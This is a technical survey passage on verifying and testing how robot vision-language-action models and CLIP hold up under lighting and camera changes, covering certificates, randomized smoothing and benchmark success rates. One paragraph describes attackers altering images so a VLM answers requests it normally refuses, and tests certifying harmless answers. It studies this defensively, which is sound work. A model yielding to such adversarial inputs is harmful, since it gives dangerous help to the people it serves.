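At the image's own starting angle, γ(φ) is just z. The margin by which label c beats a rival c′ is the inner product of γ(φ) with the difference between their caption embeddings, u_c − u_c′. Since only φ varies, it has the form

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C = R cos(φ − ψ) + C

where A and B are r times the inner products of e₁ and e₂ with u_c − u_c′, C is the inner product of z⊥ with it, R = √(A² + B²), and ψ is the angle of the point (A, B). The margin is zero at

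φ = ψ ± arccos(−C/R)

and if C is larger than R in absolute value, it is never zero. The program solves this for every pair of labels and sorts the angles. Between two neighbouring angles the label can't change, so these intervals are exact and contain no slack.

Suppose A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = −0.01 for "mug" when the only other label is "bowl". The margin is 0.02 at φ = 0 degrees and falls to zero at φ = 25.3 degrees. If the image starts at 0 degrees and the "dim" caption lies at 30 degrees, CLIP provably labels the image "mug" for the first 84 per cent of the path.

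The certificate covers only points in CLIP's embedding space, so the 84 per cent figure doesn't measure how far the lamp can be dimmed. The angle φ has no conversion to lux, or to degrees of camera rotation if the captions describe a viewpoint. Dimming a real lamp may also change z⊥, which the formula holds fixed, and there may be no image whose embedding is γ(φ).

Yang and colleagues partly allow for this by adding an error budget δ. If the true embedding lies within a distance δ of γ(φ), the margin changes by at most δ times the length of u_c − u_c′. With a length of 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the margin in the mug example has to stay above 0.01, which shortens the proven interval from 25.3 to 13.3 degrees. They tried various budgets but did not measure how large δ has to be. Under their assumption, δ must be at least the distance between the embeddings of an image and a caption that match in meaning.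 In CLIP, such pairs typically have an inner product of about 0.3, which puts them about 1.2 apart. No label can be certified once δ reaches 1, because the margin is never larger than the length of u_c − u_c′. A δ large enough to satisfy the assumption would therefore leave nothing certified, and the useful results depend on choosing a much smaller one.

To check the text directions against images, they collected image sequences that show a gradual change and fitted an arc to the embeddings. They then compared the share of the arc over which the label stays the same with the share their method predicts. The table gives the mean difference, in percentage points, on real photographs for their method and for ExactLine, an older method that blends two photographs pixel by pixel.

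| Change and dataset | ExactLine | Two captions | Captions and a reference photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, aircraft | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Viewpoint, cars | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Viewpoint, human actions | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Illumination, human actions | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Illumination, food | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Illumination, textures | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The text directions usually match better than pixel blending, but the error for aircraft viewpoints is 27 points, so the certificate is weak evidence about a moving camera. Yang and colleagues also caution that a zero can arise when the label never changes along the fitted arc, which tests very little. The comparison is also partly circular. They ranked the photographs by their CLIP similarity to the captions before selecting a sequence by hand, so the sequences already favour the order that the text direction implies.

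Even a perfect text direction would not give a result about a VLA's actions. The formula is simple because CLIP's label is determined by the largest of a few inner products. A VLA passes its image features through many more layers before it outputs a movement, and there is no comparable formula for those layers.

### A small module after the VLA

Corsi, Kim and Fox change the robot's architecture so that the part they need to verify is small. A large controller, which may be a VLA, turns the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each limited to between −1 and 1. A separate safety module with two layers of 32 units takes this list and readings from a simple sensor and chooses the action.

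In the VLA experiment, SmolVLA controls a simulated wheeled robot that has to drive to a coloured area. The safety module receives 16 numbers from SmolVLA and 11 distances from a LiDAR scanner, and it chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. By this description, the module has about 2,000 parameters.

The property has the form "if the sensor readings lie in region 𝓡, the module does not choose an unsafe action". For example, it could forbid driving forward when the scanner measures an obstacle just ahead. The camera can affect the module only through the controller's list of 16 bounded numbers, and the property has to hold for every possible list. The verification therefore doesn't need to model lighting or viewpoint, however badly a lamp or a displaced camera distorts SmolVLA's output.

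The result is still weaker than a proof in the usual sense. Corsi and colleagues use ε-ProVe, a program that splits the input space into boxes and tests random points to decide which boxes are safe. They set it to guarantee, with 99.99 per cent confidence, that unsafe inputs make up at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. It certified 91.2 per cent of the input space for the SmolVLA robot in about 45 minutes. A runtime shield checks each action in the remaining 8.8 per cent and replaces the unsafe ones.

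A robot can spend much of its time in a small part of its input space. Corsi and colleagues bound the rate of violations by 0.5 per cent times the certified volume times the robot's highest occupancy density, which measures how concentrated its time is in any part of that space. With 27 inputs, this density can be very high. If each input covers only 80 per cent of its range, the robot stays within 0.8²⁷, or about 0.24 per cent, of the space. The density is then at least 413, and the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100 per cent.

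The test results were better than the bound implied. The shield reduced the SmolVLA robot's violation rate from 2.7 per cent to zero while replacing only 1.13 per cent of actions. It also reduced the success rate from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent, a much larger drop than in the other setups. The property doesn't cover driving to the wrong area, which a robot can do while avoiding every wall.

They also ran 18 episodes on a physical robot. The robot collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it, and it reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of episodes either way. But this version navigated from a language prompt and LiDAR, without an overhead picture of the room, so the test provides no evidence about changes in lighting or camera position.

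The analysis does not cover the VLA as a whole, the accuracy of the scanner, or the motion that follows each command. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't express a rule such as "don't place a glass near the edge of a table", because the robot would need its camera to recognise the glass. Manipulation poses a further difficulty because the gripper has to touch the mug, so a rule that keeps it away from every nearby object would prevent the task.

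### Perturbations that persist across frames

A dim lamp or a crooked camera affects many of the images in a robot's video stream in the same way. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) uses this kind of regularity to tighten proofs for networks that process video. It assumes that an altered pixel changes by the same amount in several consecutive frames, as it might if someone put a sticker on a road sign.

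Suppose a neuron in the first layer multiplies a pixel by 0.5 in one frame and by −0.4 in the next, and the pixel can change by up to 0.1 in each frame. The neuron's value can move by 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 if the two changes are independent, but by only 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.01 if they are equal. Varghese and colleagues add up the weights of all linked pixels this way to get exact limits for the first layer. For the remaining layers, they use either separate limits for each neuron or a product of Lipschitz constants, and both versions are sound. They also tried a third version that samples points on an ellipsoid, which they present only as an estimate.

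They report that the method certifies up to 1.7 times as many inputs as earlier techniques at the same perturbation size. Most of the networks have nine or ten layers and process small images. One network chooses among three steering directions from 32-by-32-pixel driving images and is correct on 84 per cent of unaltered images. The largest is a video version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

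Few other groups have tried to verify video networks. *NNV3* (2026) lists one earlier attempt, which covered only changes in apparent motion between frames, but Varghese and colleagues cite several, including a direct predecessor called VideoStar.

The perturbations in this work are bounded noise in chosen frames or patches, not lighting or camera movement. The same idea should also work for a brightness shift that is constant across frames, which would need only one uncertain number for the whole video. But a recorded video is an easier case than a robot, because its later frames don't depend on the network's earlier outputs.

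### Camera movement with a frozen image encoder

Huang and colleagues come closest to a proof about camera position and robot actions. They test small rotations and shifts of a fixed camera on LIBERO's Long tasks. Their policy is much smaller than a typical VLA's action generator. They freeze its image encoder, reduce the encoder's output to a few numbers, draw a box around those numbers, and propagate the box through the policy and all its flow-matching steps. They don't propagate bounds through the encoder itself because the result would be too loose to use.

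This part is deterministic, since every point in the box provably leads to actions within the calculated limits. The connection between the camera and the box is statistical, because Huang and colleagues moved the camera at random in 180 test states and made the box just large enough to contain 95 per cent of the resulting shifts in the features. Some permitted camera positions can therefore produce features outside the box.

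Huang and colleagues use the width of the limits as a penalty during training and get the final guarantee from sampling. For each test run, they draw one random camera position and record the largest change in any action number. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these changes is a limit that a new run will stay within with at least 95 per cent probability, provided its starting state and camera position come from the same distribution. They report that their training lowers this limit without harming task performance, and that the limit was higher with three other training methods. The limit doesn't cover the gripper's open-or-close command, so the robot can still drop the mug in a run that stays within it.

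## Statistical certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any network size or layer type, including models far too large for bound propagation. It averages the outputs over random noise and derives a certificate from how often they agree. However, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the averaged model rather than the one the developers trained.

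### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work uses. They start with an ordinary classifier, such as a network that labels a photograph "mug" or "bowl". They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, record the classifier's label, and repeat this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier outputs the most frequent label.

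Suppose the winning label has probability p on a noisy copy. In the two-class form, the certified radius is

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1, and 0.977 becomes 2). The smoothed classifier provably gives the same label to every image closer than R to the original. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. With more than two labels, a tester can still use this formula by counting all the losing labels as one.

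Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates a lower bound from the votes. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard procedure, in which the tester uses a small batch of samples to pick the likely winner and a separate, larger batch to bound its probability. If all n samples in the larger batch vote for that winner, the bound is α^(1/n), where the error level α is the accepted chance that the bound is too high. If the true p were below this value, n unanimous votes would occur with probability less than α.

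The table shows the result for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 when every vote agrees.

| Samples | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

The radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. Doubling it from 0.62 would take about 16 million unanimous votes. Dissenting votes also reduce it, and with 10 out of 1,000 the certified radius is only about 0.49.

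More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images as correct within a radius of 0.5. Their smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For a radius of 3 they used four times as much noise, and the certified share fell to 12 per cent and accuracy on unaltered images to 44 per cent.

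### Why the radius holds

Changing the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of votes for each label can't change much, even if the change moves the image itself across the boundary between "mug" and "bowl".

The proof turns this into a number by assuming the worst about the network. The tester knows only that "mug" has probability p in the original cloud. Many different classifiers would produce that p, and the proof looks for the one that loses the most "mug" votes after the shift. As *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains, that classifier outputs "mug" for images that are likely in the original cloud and unlikely in the shifted one. With Gaussian noise, its boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction of the shift, so the probability of "mug" falls to

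Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

For the 1,000 unanimous votes in the table, a shift of 0.25 leaves at least 93 per cent of the votes for "mug", and a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 68 per cent. The guaranteed share falls to one half at a shift of 0.62, so the certificate does not cover larger shifts.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to any architecture. R is also the largest radius anyone can certify from p alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its label just beyond R. A real network may withstand a much larger change, but proving that would require more information about the network.

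### Noise on brightness and camera position

Pixel noise is poorly suited to certifying robustness to lighting changes. Adding a brightness shift b to all 150,528 of OpenVLA's input numbers moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 388·b. A certified radius of 0.95 covers shifts of up to 0.0024, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, but even σ = 1 would cover only two or three steps.

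A better method is to add the same random brightness shift to every pixel. Two successive shifts equal one shift by their sum, so the brightness shift b can take the place of the pixel values in the earlier proof. With σ = 0.1, 1,000 unanimous votes certify every brightness shift up to 0.25, about a hundred times further than with separate noise on each pixel. The guarantee fails where the camera has already cut off pixels at black or white, because a second shift can't recover the detail lost in the first.

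*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds noise to rotation angles and image shifts. Because of interpolation, rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 3 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by 8, so some of the paper's certificates include a bound on the interpolation error. *GSmooth* (2022) later extended smoothing to more complex image changes.

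In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022), Hu, Liu and colleagues apply the idea to camera position. They render every view from a dense 3D point cloud of the room, so two camera movements in a row produce the same view as one combined movement. Their dataset, MetaRoom, contains 20 household objects on a table in a simulated room. For each of 120 test views, they draw 1,000 random camera positions around the original, render the view from each, and take the majority label.

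For movement towards or away from the object, they used σ = 10 centimetres. Certifying a range of ±10 centimetres then requires a lower bound on p above 0.841. The smoothed networks met this condition with the correct label in 81.7 per cent of views, at 99 per cent confidence per view. The larger of the two networks, ResNet-50, reached only 55.8 per cent when trained without moved cameras. By comparison, deterministic verifiers are tested on movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre in the benchmark from the same dataset in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

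Hu and colleagues also put a camera on the hand of a real robot arm and smoothed over ten views per decision. They tested 114 views of six objects, with movements of up to 1.25 centimetres or 2.5 degrees, and counted a view as robust if the label was right at all ten tested positions. Smoothing raised the count by zero to four views, depending on the direction of movement. They issued no certificates in this test.

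The arm experiment also illustrates a practical problem. To run a classifier with camera noise, a robot needs pictures from many positions for every decision. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, call this "camera shaking" and avoid it by returning to pixel noise, which software can add to a single picture. They render and certify views at camera positions so close together that every pixel in an intermediate view matches the same pixel in one of the two neighbouring views. The distance from the intermediate view to the nearer neighbour is therefore at most the distance between the neighbours divided by √2. If the certified radius is larger than this bound, the label holds for every view between the neighbours.

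For movements of up to 10 millimetres, the pixel-noise method used 3,500 rendered views instead of 10,000. It certified 39.2 per cent of test views, compared with 49.1 per cent for camera noise. Without a diffusion model to clean each noisy image before classification, it certified 22.3 per cent. The comparison probably understates the advantage of camera noise, because that older method was tested here on networks trained for pixel noise. With its own networks, it had certified 81.7 per cent at ten times the distance. Both methods need 3D data about the scene, although a variant of the pixel-noise method can work from a single depth image if the scene meets a convexity condition.

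### Vision-language models and robot commands

VLMs and VLAs generate text or actions instead of choosing from a short list of labels, and two noisy images may produce different sentences with the same meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an oracle, a second program that sorts each output into one of a few classes so that the ordinary vote can work on the classes. The oracle can label answers harmful or harmless, or group answers that mean the same thing. The paper's robot example is Stretch 3, a service robot with commands such as base-forward, gripper-close and base-turn-left-slow. Each command is already a class, and a simple program can correct any typing errors in the model's output.

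The oracle is usually another language model and makes mistakes. Seferis and colleagues assume two classes and an error rate ε below one half. If q is the share of votes that the oracle assigns to the winning class, the true share is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. The true share is higher than the observed one because errors move the observed share towards 0.5. A tester who doesn't know ε can therefore use q as a safe lower bound. This is better than guessing ε, because overestimating ε would also overestimate p.

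The argument depends on the oracle making both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Suppose it labels 30 per cent of harmful answers harmless and never makes the opposite error. If only 40 per cent of the answers are harmless, the oracle labels 58 per cent harmless, and with enough samples the procedure certifies "harmless" for a model whose answers are mostly harmful. Before relying on such a certificate, a tester would need to measure both error rates on human-labelled answers. The published algorithm also uses the same samples to choose the winning class and to bound its probability, which can double the stated error level when there are two classes.

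Because each vote requires a full answer from a large model, Seferis and colleagues estimate how much of the radius remains with fewer samples. On average, n samples give a fraction of about

1 − 1.64·z/√n

of the radius that unlimited samples would give, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The formula predicts 46 per cent for 100 samples, 83 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 10,000. It assumes that nearly all inputs have a majority probability above 0.7, and Seferis and colleagues report that their estimates for VLAs fit the pattern.

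They say the law also holds for single inputs, but it is too optimistic when the votes are nearly unanimous. In the table above, 1,000 samples give 65 per cent of the radius for 100,000, while the law predicts 84 per cent. The radius for a unanimous vote keeps growing as samples are added and does not approach a final value.

An attacker can alter a picture so that a VLM answers a request it would normally refuse, such as one for instructions for a bank robbery. Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, with the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle. They added pixel noise with σ = 0.5, kept the text fixed, and calculated the radius within which most answers stay harmless. With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60 per cent of the average with 1,000 samples and about half of the average with 10,000. They couldn't certify one of the four prompts they plotted, because most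 of LLaVA's answers to it were harmful.

They describe the loss from using a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual samples as minimal, but losing half the radius matters if the aim is to cover as wide a range as possible. It matters less if the range is fixed in advance, because certifying a radius equal to σ only requires p to be above 0.841, and 100 unanimous votes establish that p is at least 0.933.

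The experiments don't include a robot, a lamp or a moving camera. Applying the method to Stretch 3 with pixel noise would certify only tiny brightness changes, for the same reason as with OpenVLA. Certifying a useful range of lighting would require adding noise to the lighting parameters instead.

### The smoothed model and the deployed model

The theorem applies to the majority vote, although Seferis and colleagues call their radius a sound lower bound for "the original VLM". The original model runs on one clean image, and its output on that image has no measurable effect on p. The model could output "gripper-open" on the clean image and "gripper-close" on 99 per cent of the noisy copies, and the certificate would cover "gripper-close".

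The usual reply is to deploy the smoothed model, but the robot then has to collect many votes at every query. If it collects only a few, it may pick the wrong winner, especially near the certified radius, where the guaranteed majority is barely more than half.

Another reply is possible when the noise represents something physical. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows any random function, so the "classifier" can be a whole episode that ends in success or failure, with camera position as its input. Suppose a robot with an unmodified VLA completes at least 97 per cent of episodes when the camera's sideways position varies randomly with σ = 2 centimetres. If the centre of that variation moves by 1 centimetre, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 91 per cent. This guarantee covers the closed loop and the deployed model, but it only describes averages over camera positions, so the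 robot could still fail every time at one particular position.

### The chance of error and the cost

Smoothing is not strictly sound in the sense used for verifiers. At α = 0.001, up to one in 1,000 certificates may be wrong on average. The 2023 workshop paper *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* considers such false certificates unacceptable in safety-critical uses and proposes a deterministic method instead. However, a tester can make errors much rarer with only a slightly smaller radius. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius from 0.95 to 0.91.

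The number of forward passes is a bigger obstacle. At OpenVLA's six queries per second, 1,000 votes run one at a time would take nearly three minutes, and 100,000 would take more than four and a half hours. Running votes in parallel is faster. On four A100 data-centre GPUs, Seferis and colleagues needed 1.6 seconds for up to about 50 LLaVA answers, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. An OpenVLA action is much shorter than a typical chat answer, so each vote should take less time, but a robot that queries its model every half-second would still need a lot of hardware.

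Nirala and colleagues found a faster way to recertify CLIP after a user changes the captions. They store the embeddings of the noisy images and compare them with the new captions, which was 46 times faster than starting again. A version that replaces the stored embeddings with a fitted normal distribution was 137 times faster but no longer provides a provable certificate. They also adapted incremental smoothing, which measures how often the old and new classifiers disagree and subtracts that rate from p. It ran between 0.94 and 1.68 times as fast as the standard method. Storing embeddings would help less when a VLA receives a new instruction, because the language model would have to process the stored image features again.

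### Continuous actions

Continuous actions don't belong to classes, so Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the output range into bins, as OpenVLA already does. But noise can easily spread the votes over several neighbouring bins so that none has a majority. In the vote, an error of one bin also counts the same as an error across the whole range.

A tester can instead define two classes around a reference action, "within tolerance" and "outside". Suppose a random brightness shift with σ = 0.1 leaves the commanded gripper position within 5 millimetres of the reference in 950 of 1,000 samples. At α = 0.001, the lower bound on p is about 0.925, and the certified brightness shift is 0.14. For any shift up to that size, more than half of the noisy copies give a position within 5 millimetres of the reference. Their median is therefore also within 5 millimetres, so the robot can use it as its action.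 The method also works for a flow-matching model such as π0, because the model's random start only adds to the randomness in the vote.

This bounds one number, but a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each needs 350 bounds. Their error levels add up, so each bound needs a much lower error level. The median can also be a bad action. If the model steers the gripper to the left of a glass on half of the noisy copies and to the right on the other half, the median may steer it into the glass. The tester would get no certificate in that case, but a robot that always uses the median would still hit the glass.

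*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applied smoothing to a continuous output, a pedestrian's future path. In one example, an attack on the input moved the original model's prediction by more than 2 metres, while the smoothed model's prediction stayed within the certified bound under attack. Huang and colleagues treat both camera methods from Hu's group as guarantees about perception, not about a robot policy's actions.

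## Success rates measured under sampled conditions

The most direct test of a VLA is to change the light or the camera in a simulator, run the unmodified model, and count how often the robot completes its task. This tests the whole closed loop, which no proof has yet covered for a full-sized VLA. But the success rate depends heavily on the conditions the tester chooses.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, 2,000 for each of seven factors. They varied the lighting, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting joint angles, the object layout, the background textures, the image noise and the wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent for the ten models they tested.

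| Model | Unperturbed | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all task groups | 97.6 | 91.6 | 57.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 15.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 4.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 4.3 |
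| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 58.3 |
| Mean | 90.6 | 61.0 | 28.5 |

Camera changes lower success rates the most on average, and new starting joint angles are almost as harmful, with a mean success rate of 30.5 per cent. Lighting changes do about as much harm as a new object layout. Models vary widely around these means, though. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the external camera, lose between 50 and 72 points when the light changes, while the best OpenVLA-OFT version loses 6.

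LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a model with a wrist camera keeps one view from its usual position. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of tasks. With both images black, success fell to nearly zero. The camera column therefore measures only the effect of moving the external camera, and moving the wrist camera could give very different results.

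The camera changes are also large. The camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees. A camera that has moved 75 degrees shows the table almost from the side, though Fei and colleagues call their perturbations modest. No common scale exists for comparing a 45-degree camera move with a red lamp or stronger highlights.

After the first tests, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most models had solved and balanced the rest across the types of change within each factor. This left 10,030 tasks, including 1,142 for light and 1,599 for camera. On this set, all ten models scored higher for light and lower for camera than in the table above, and the difference between the two means grew from 33 to 41 points. Removing solved tasks would normally lower scores, so the balancing step probably dropped many of the harder light tasks.

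They then sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models solved them. Level 1 contains tasks that all four solved, and level 5 contains tasks that none solved. A level-5 light is therefore not necessarily dimmer than a level-1 light, and those four models' average score necessarily falls from 100 per cent at level 1 to zero at level 5. *LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also uses progressive difficulty levels, for abilities such as spatial generalisation and object recognition.

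Further training changed the ranking of the factors. Fei and colleagues trained an OpenVLA-OFT model on more than 20,000 successful episodes with varied scenes, lighting and cameras. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, close to its 94.9 per cent under lighting changes. Much of the original weakness therefore came from the lack of camera variation in the training data. However, the new training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the improvement may not extend to positions further away. The training data contained no new starting joint angles, and the model's success rate when those angles changed reached only 30.3 per cent.

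Testing factors separately can also overstate robustness. OpenVLA-OFT keeps 88 per cent of its unperturbed success rate under light changes and 61 per cent under camera changes. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 54 per cent (0.88 × 0.61) under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of factors with 2,000 trials each and found that the model consistently kept less than independence would predict.

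### VLATest

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a program that randomly chooses a scene's objects, their positions and the number of distracting objects, and can then change the light intensity and the camera pose. The study generated 18,604 scenes in ManiSkill2, another robot simulator, and tested seven models, including OpenVLA and several versions of RT-1, an earlier robot model from Google. The four tasks were to pick up an object, move it near another, put it on top of another, and put it inside another.

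In the default light, the models completed 1,434 of 28,000 runs, about 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues reran each of these successes three times with a new light intensity and three times with a new camera pose. The intensity ranged from one-twentieth to 20 times the default. The camera moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees around each axis. The models repeated 61.3 per cent of their successes in the new light and 34.0 per cent with the new camera pose.

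These percentages are not directly comparable with the LIBERO-Plus scores, because the second test excluded scenes that failed in the default light. A scene that would have succeeded only in brighter light could not raise the result. A model with any randomness in its actions would also fail some of the remaining scenes if they were rerun under identical conditions, so the fair baseline is somewhat below 100 per cent.

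The difference between the light and camera results comes mostly from one task, moving one object near another, in which the models kept 95 per cent of their successes in new light and 27 per cent with a new camera. For picking up an object, they kept 45 and 41 per cent. Three models passed all 750 light reruns of the moving task, at up to 20 times the normal brightness, yet lost half or more of their pick-up successes. A fault that left the light unchanged in the moving task would produce the same pattern, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on the 61.3 per cent figure. The published table also misstates OpenVLA's overall share for light as 77.9 per cent, when its counts for the four tasks give 82 per cent.

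The overall score also depends on how the program draws the light intensity. If it draws uniformly between 1 and 20 times the default, half of the brighter lights are more than 10.5 times the default, and only about 5 per cent are less than twice as bright. Drawing uniformly on a logarithmic scale would put 23 per cent below twice the default. Wang and colleagues found that the models kept about 40 per cent of their successes above 8 times the default intensity and around 70 per cent below 2.5 times. Logarithmic sampling would therefore have given the same models a higher overall score over the same range.

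Wang and colleagues also report that with 1,000 scenes per task, target positions covered 100 per cent of the table. Ten scenes covered about 10 per cent and 100 scenes about 64 per cent, which is what random draws into 100 equal squares would give. Full coverage means that at least one target object landed in every square. It doesn't measure how well the tests covered the range of light or camera settings.

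### VLA-GAUGE

In *VLA-GAUGE*, a newer benchmark, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) spread the test points more evenly by dividing each continuous range into subintervals and drawing values uniformly within each one. They check that every value visibly changes the scene, leaves the task physically possible and doesn't alter its goal. The benchmark has 268 values for 33 properties of the scene, image or robot, or about eight per property.

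Suppose the range is divided into eight equal subintervals, with one random draw from each. Any failing band as wide as two subintervals must contain a whole subinterval, so at least one draw will land in it, whereas eight independent draws from the full range could all miss it. Subintervals hardly help with narrow bands. A band that fills 1 per cent of the range and lies inside one subinterval has a 92 per cent chance of being missed, practically the same as with independent draws.

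Xiao and colleagues applied each value to 18 scenes and ran two models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA. They report an R-Score, which measures how much of its unperturbed performance a model keeps, with 100 meaning no loss. These are the average scores of the two models over the tested values:

| Change | Highest R-Score | Lowest R-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse light | 102.7 | 91.7 |
| Shift of the camera image | 102.5 | 64.2 |
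| Action noise | 90.9 | 30.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 89.0 | 13.6 |

Diffuse light did little harm, and scores above 100 are probably random variation. Shifting the finished image is not the same as moving the camera. When the image was rotated 30 degrees, π0.5 scored 40.6 points lower than the other model. Given this difference, results from two models can't establish a general ranking of factors.

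Xiao and colleagues then tested 12 models on 270 scenes under three combinations of changes. The mean R-Score was 16.5 for action noise with a new starting position, 8.5 for a combination of four changes, and 2.9 for a combination of eight that included light direction. The overall mean was 9.3. The scores are low partly because the selection procedure looked for combinations that badly harmed both reference models' performance, and used values that had already proved harmful or on which the two models had performed differently. Because the conditions were deliberately difficult, the scores are a poor guide to performance in everyday kitchen use.

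### Severity and the ranking of factors

LIBERO-Plus and VLATest find that models keep similar shares of their success, but this agreement is largely a coincidence, since the models, tasks and ranges of change differ. In LIBERO-Plus, mean success falls to 67 per cent of its unperturbed level when the lighting changes and to 31 per cent when the camera moves. In VLATest, the shares are 61 and 34 per cent. The camera moves only a few centimetres in VLATest, compared with 75 degrees around the scene in LIBERO-Plus.

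VLATest gives stronger evidence than LIBERO-Plus that camera position matters, because small camera movements lowered success rates more overall than large changes in brightness did, though this is subject to the doubt about one of its tasks. LIBERO-Plus mainly shows that most of the tested models fail when the camera moves far from its training position. Neither can establish that camera changes are inherently more harmful than lighting changes, because a tester who moved the camera by at most 1 centimetre and switched the lamps off completely would almost certainly get the opposite ranking.

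Benchmarks with longer lists of changes have the same problem, including the one in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo et al., 2026), which tests 17 perturbations. A fairer comparison would measure how much the light and the camera vary where the robot will work, and then draw both from those distributions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines performance this way, as the average result over a distribution of real environments that can vary in lighting, backgrounds and object positions.

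### What 500 successes establish

Once the distribution is fixed, a sampled test can support a precise statistical claim. The calculation is the same as for unanimous votes in randomized smoothing. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 500 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.6 per cent. One failure in those 500 trials would raise it to about 0.95 per cent.

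Researchers often run 500 episodes for each LIBERO group, as *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) does. That paper estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. If every episode succeeds, each new sample also contains 500 successes, so the calculated margin of error is zero, although the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent.

The 3/n bound doesn't depend on how many parameters are varied, so 500 random settings of the six spotlight parameters give the same 0.6 per cent bound as 500 random brightness levels.

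The trials must be independent draws of the condition being tested. If a tester picks ten lamps at random and runs 50 episodes under each, the 500 episodes include only ten independent draws of lighting. Even if no episode fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of lamps that cause failures is 26 per cent. The usual 500 LIBERO episodes all have the same lighting, so they provide no such bound.

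Errors in recording success also matter. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports rechecking about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 real-world trials and finding that the success labels disagreed in 2.31 per cent of them. With labels of that quality, a 0.6 per cent bound on a physical robot's failure rate would be meaningless. Simulators avoid most of these errors because they check the goal automatically.

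### The failing band that sampling misses

Suppose the robot always fails in a narrow band that fills 0.1 per cent of the range and always succeeds elsewhere. The chance that 500 uniform draws all miss the band is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the tester will report a perfect score more often than not. The tester would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the band at least once. The perfect score is consistent with the bound, since 0.1 per cent is less than 0.6 per cent.

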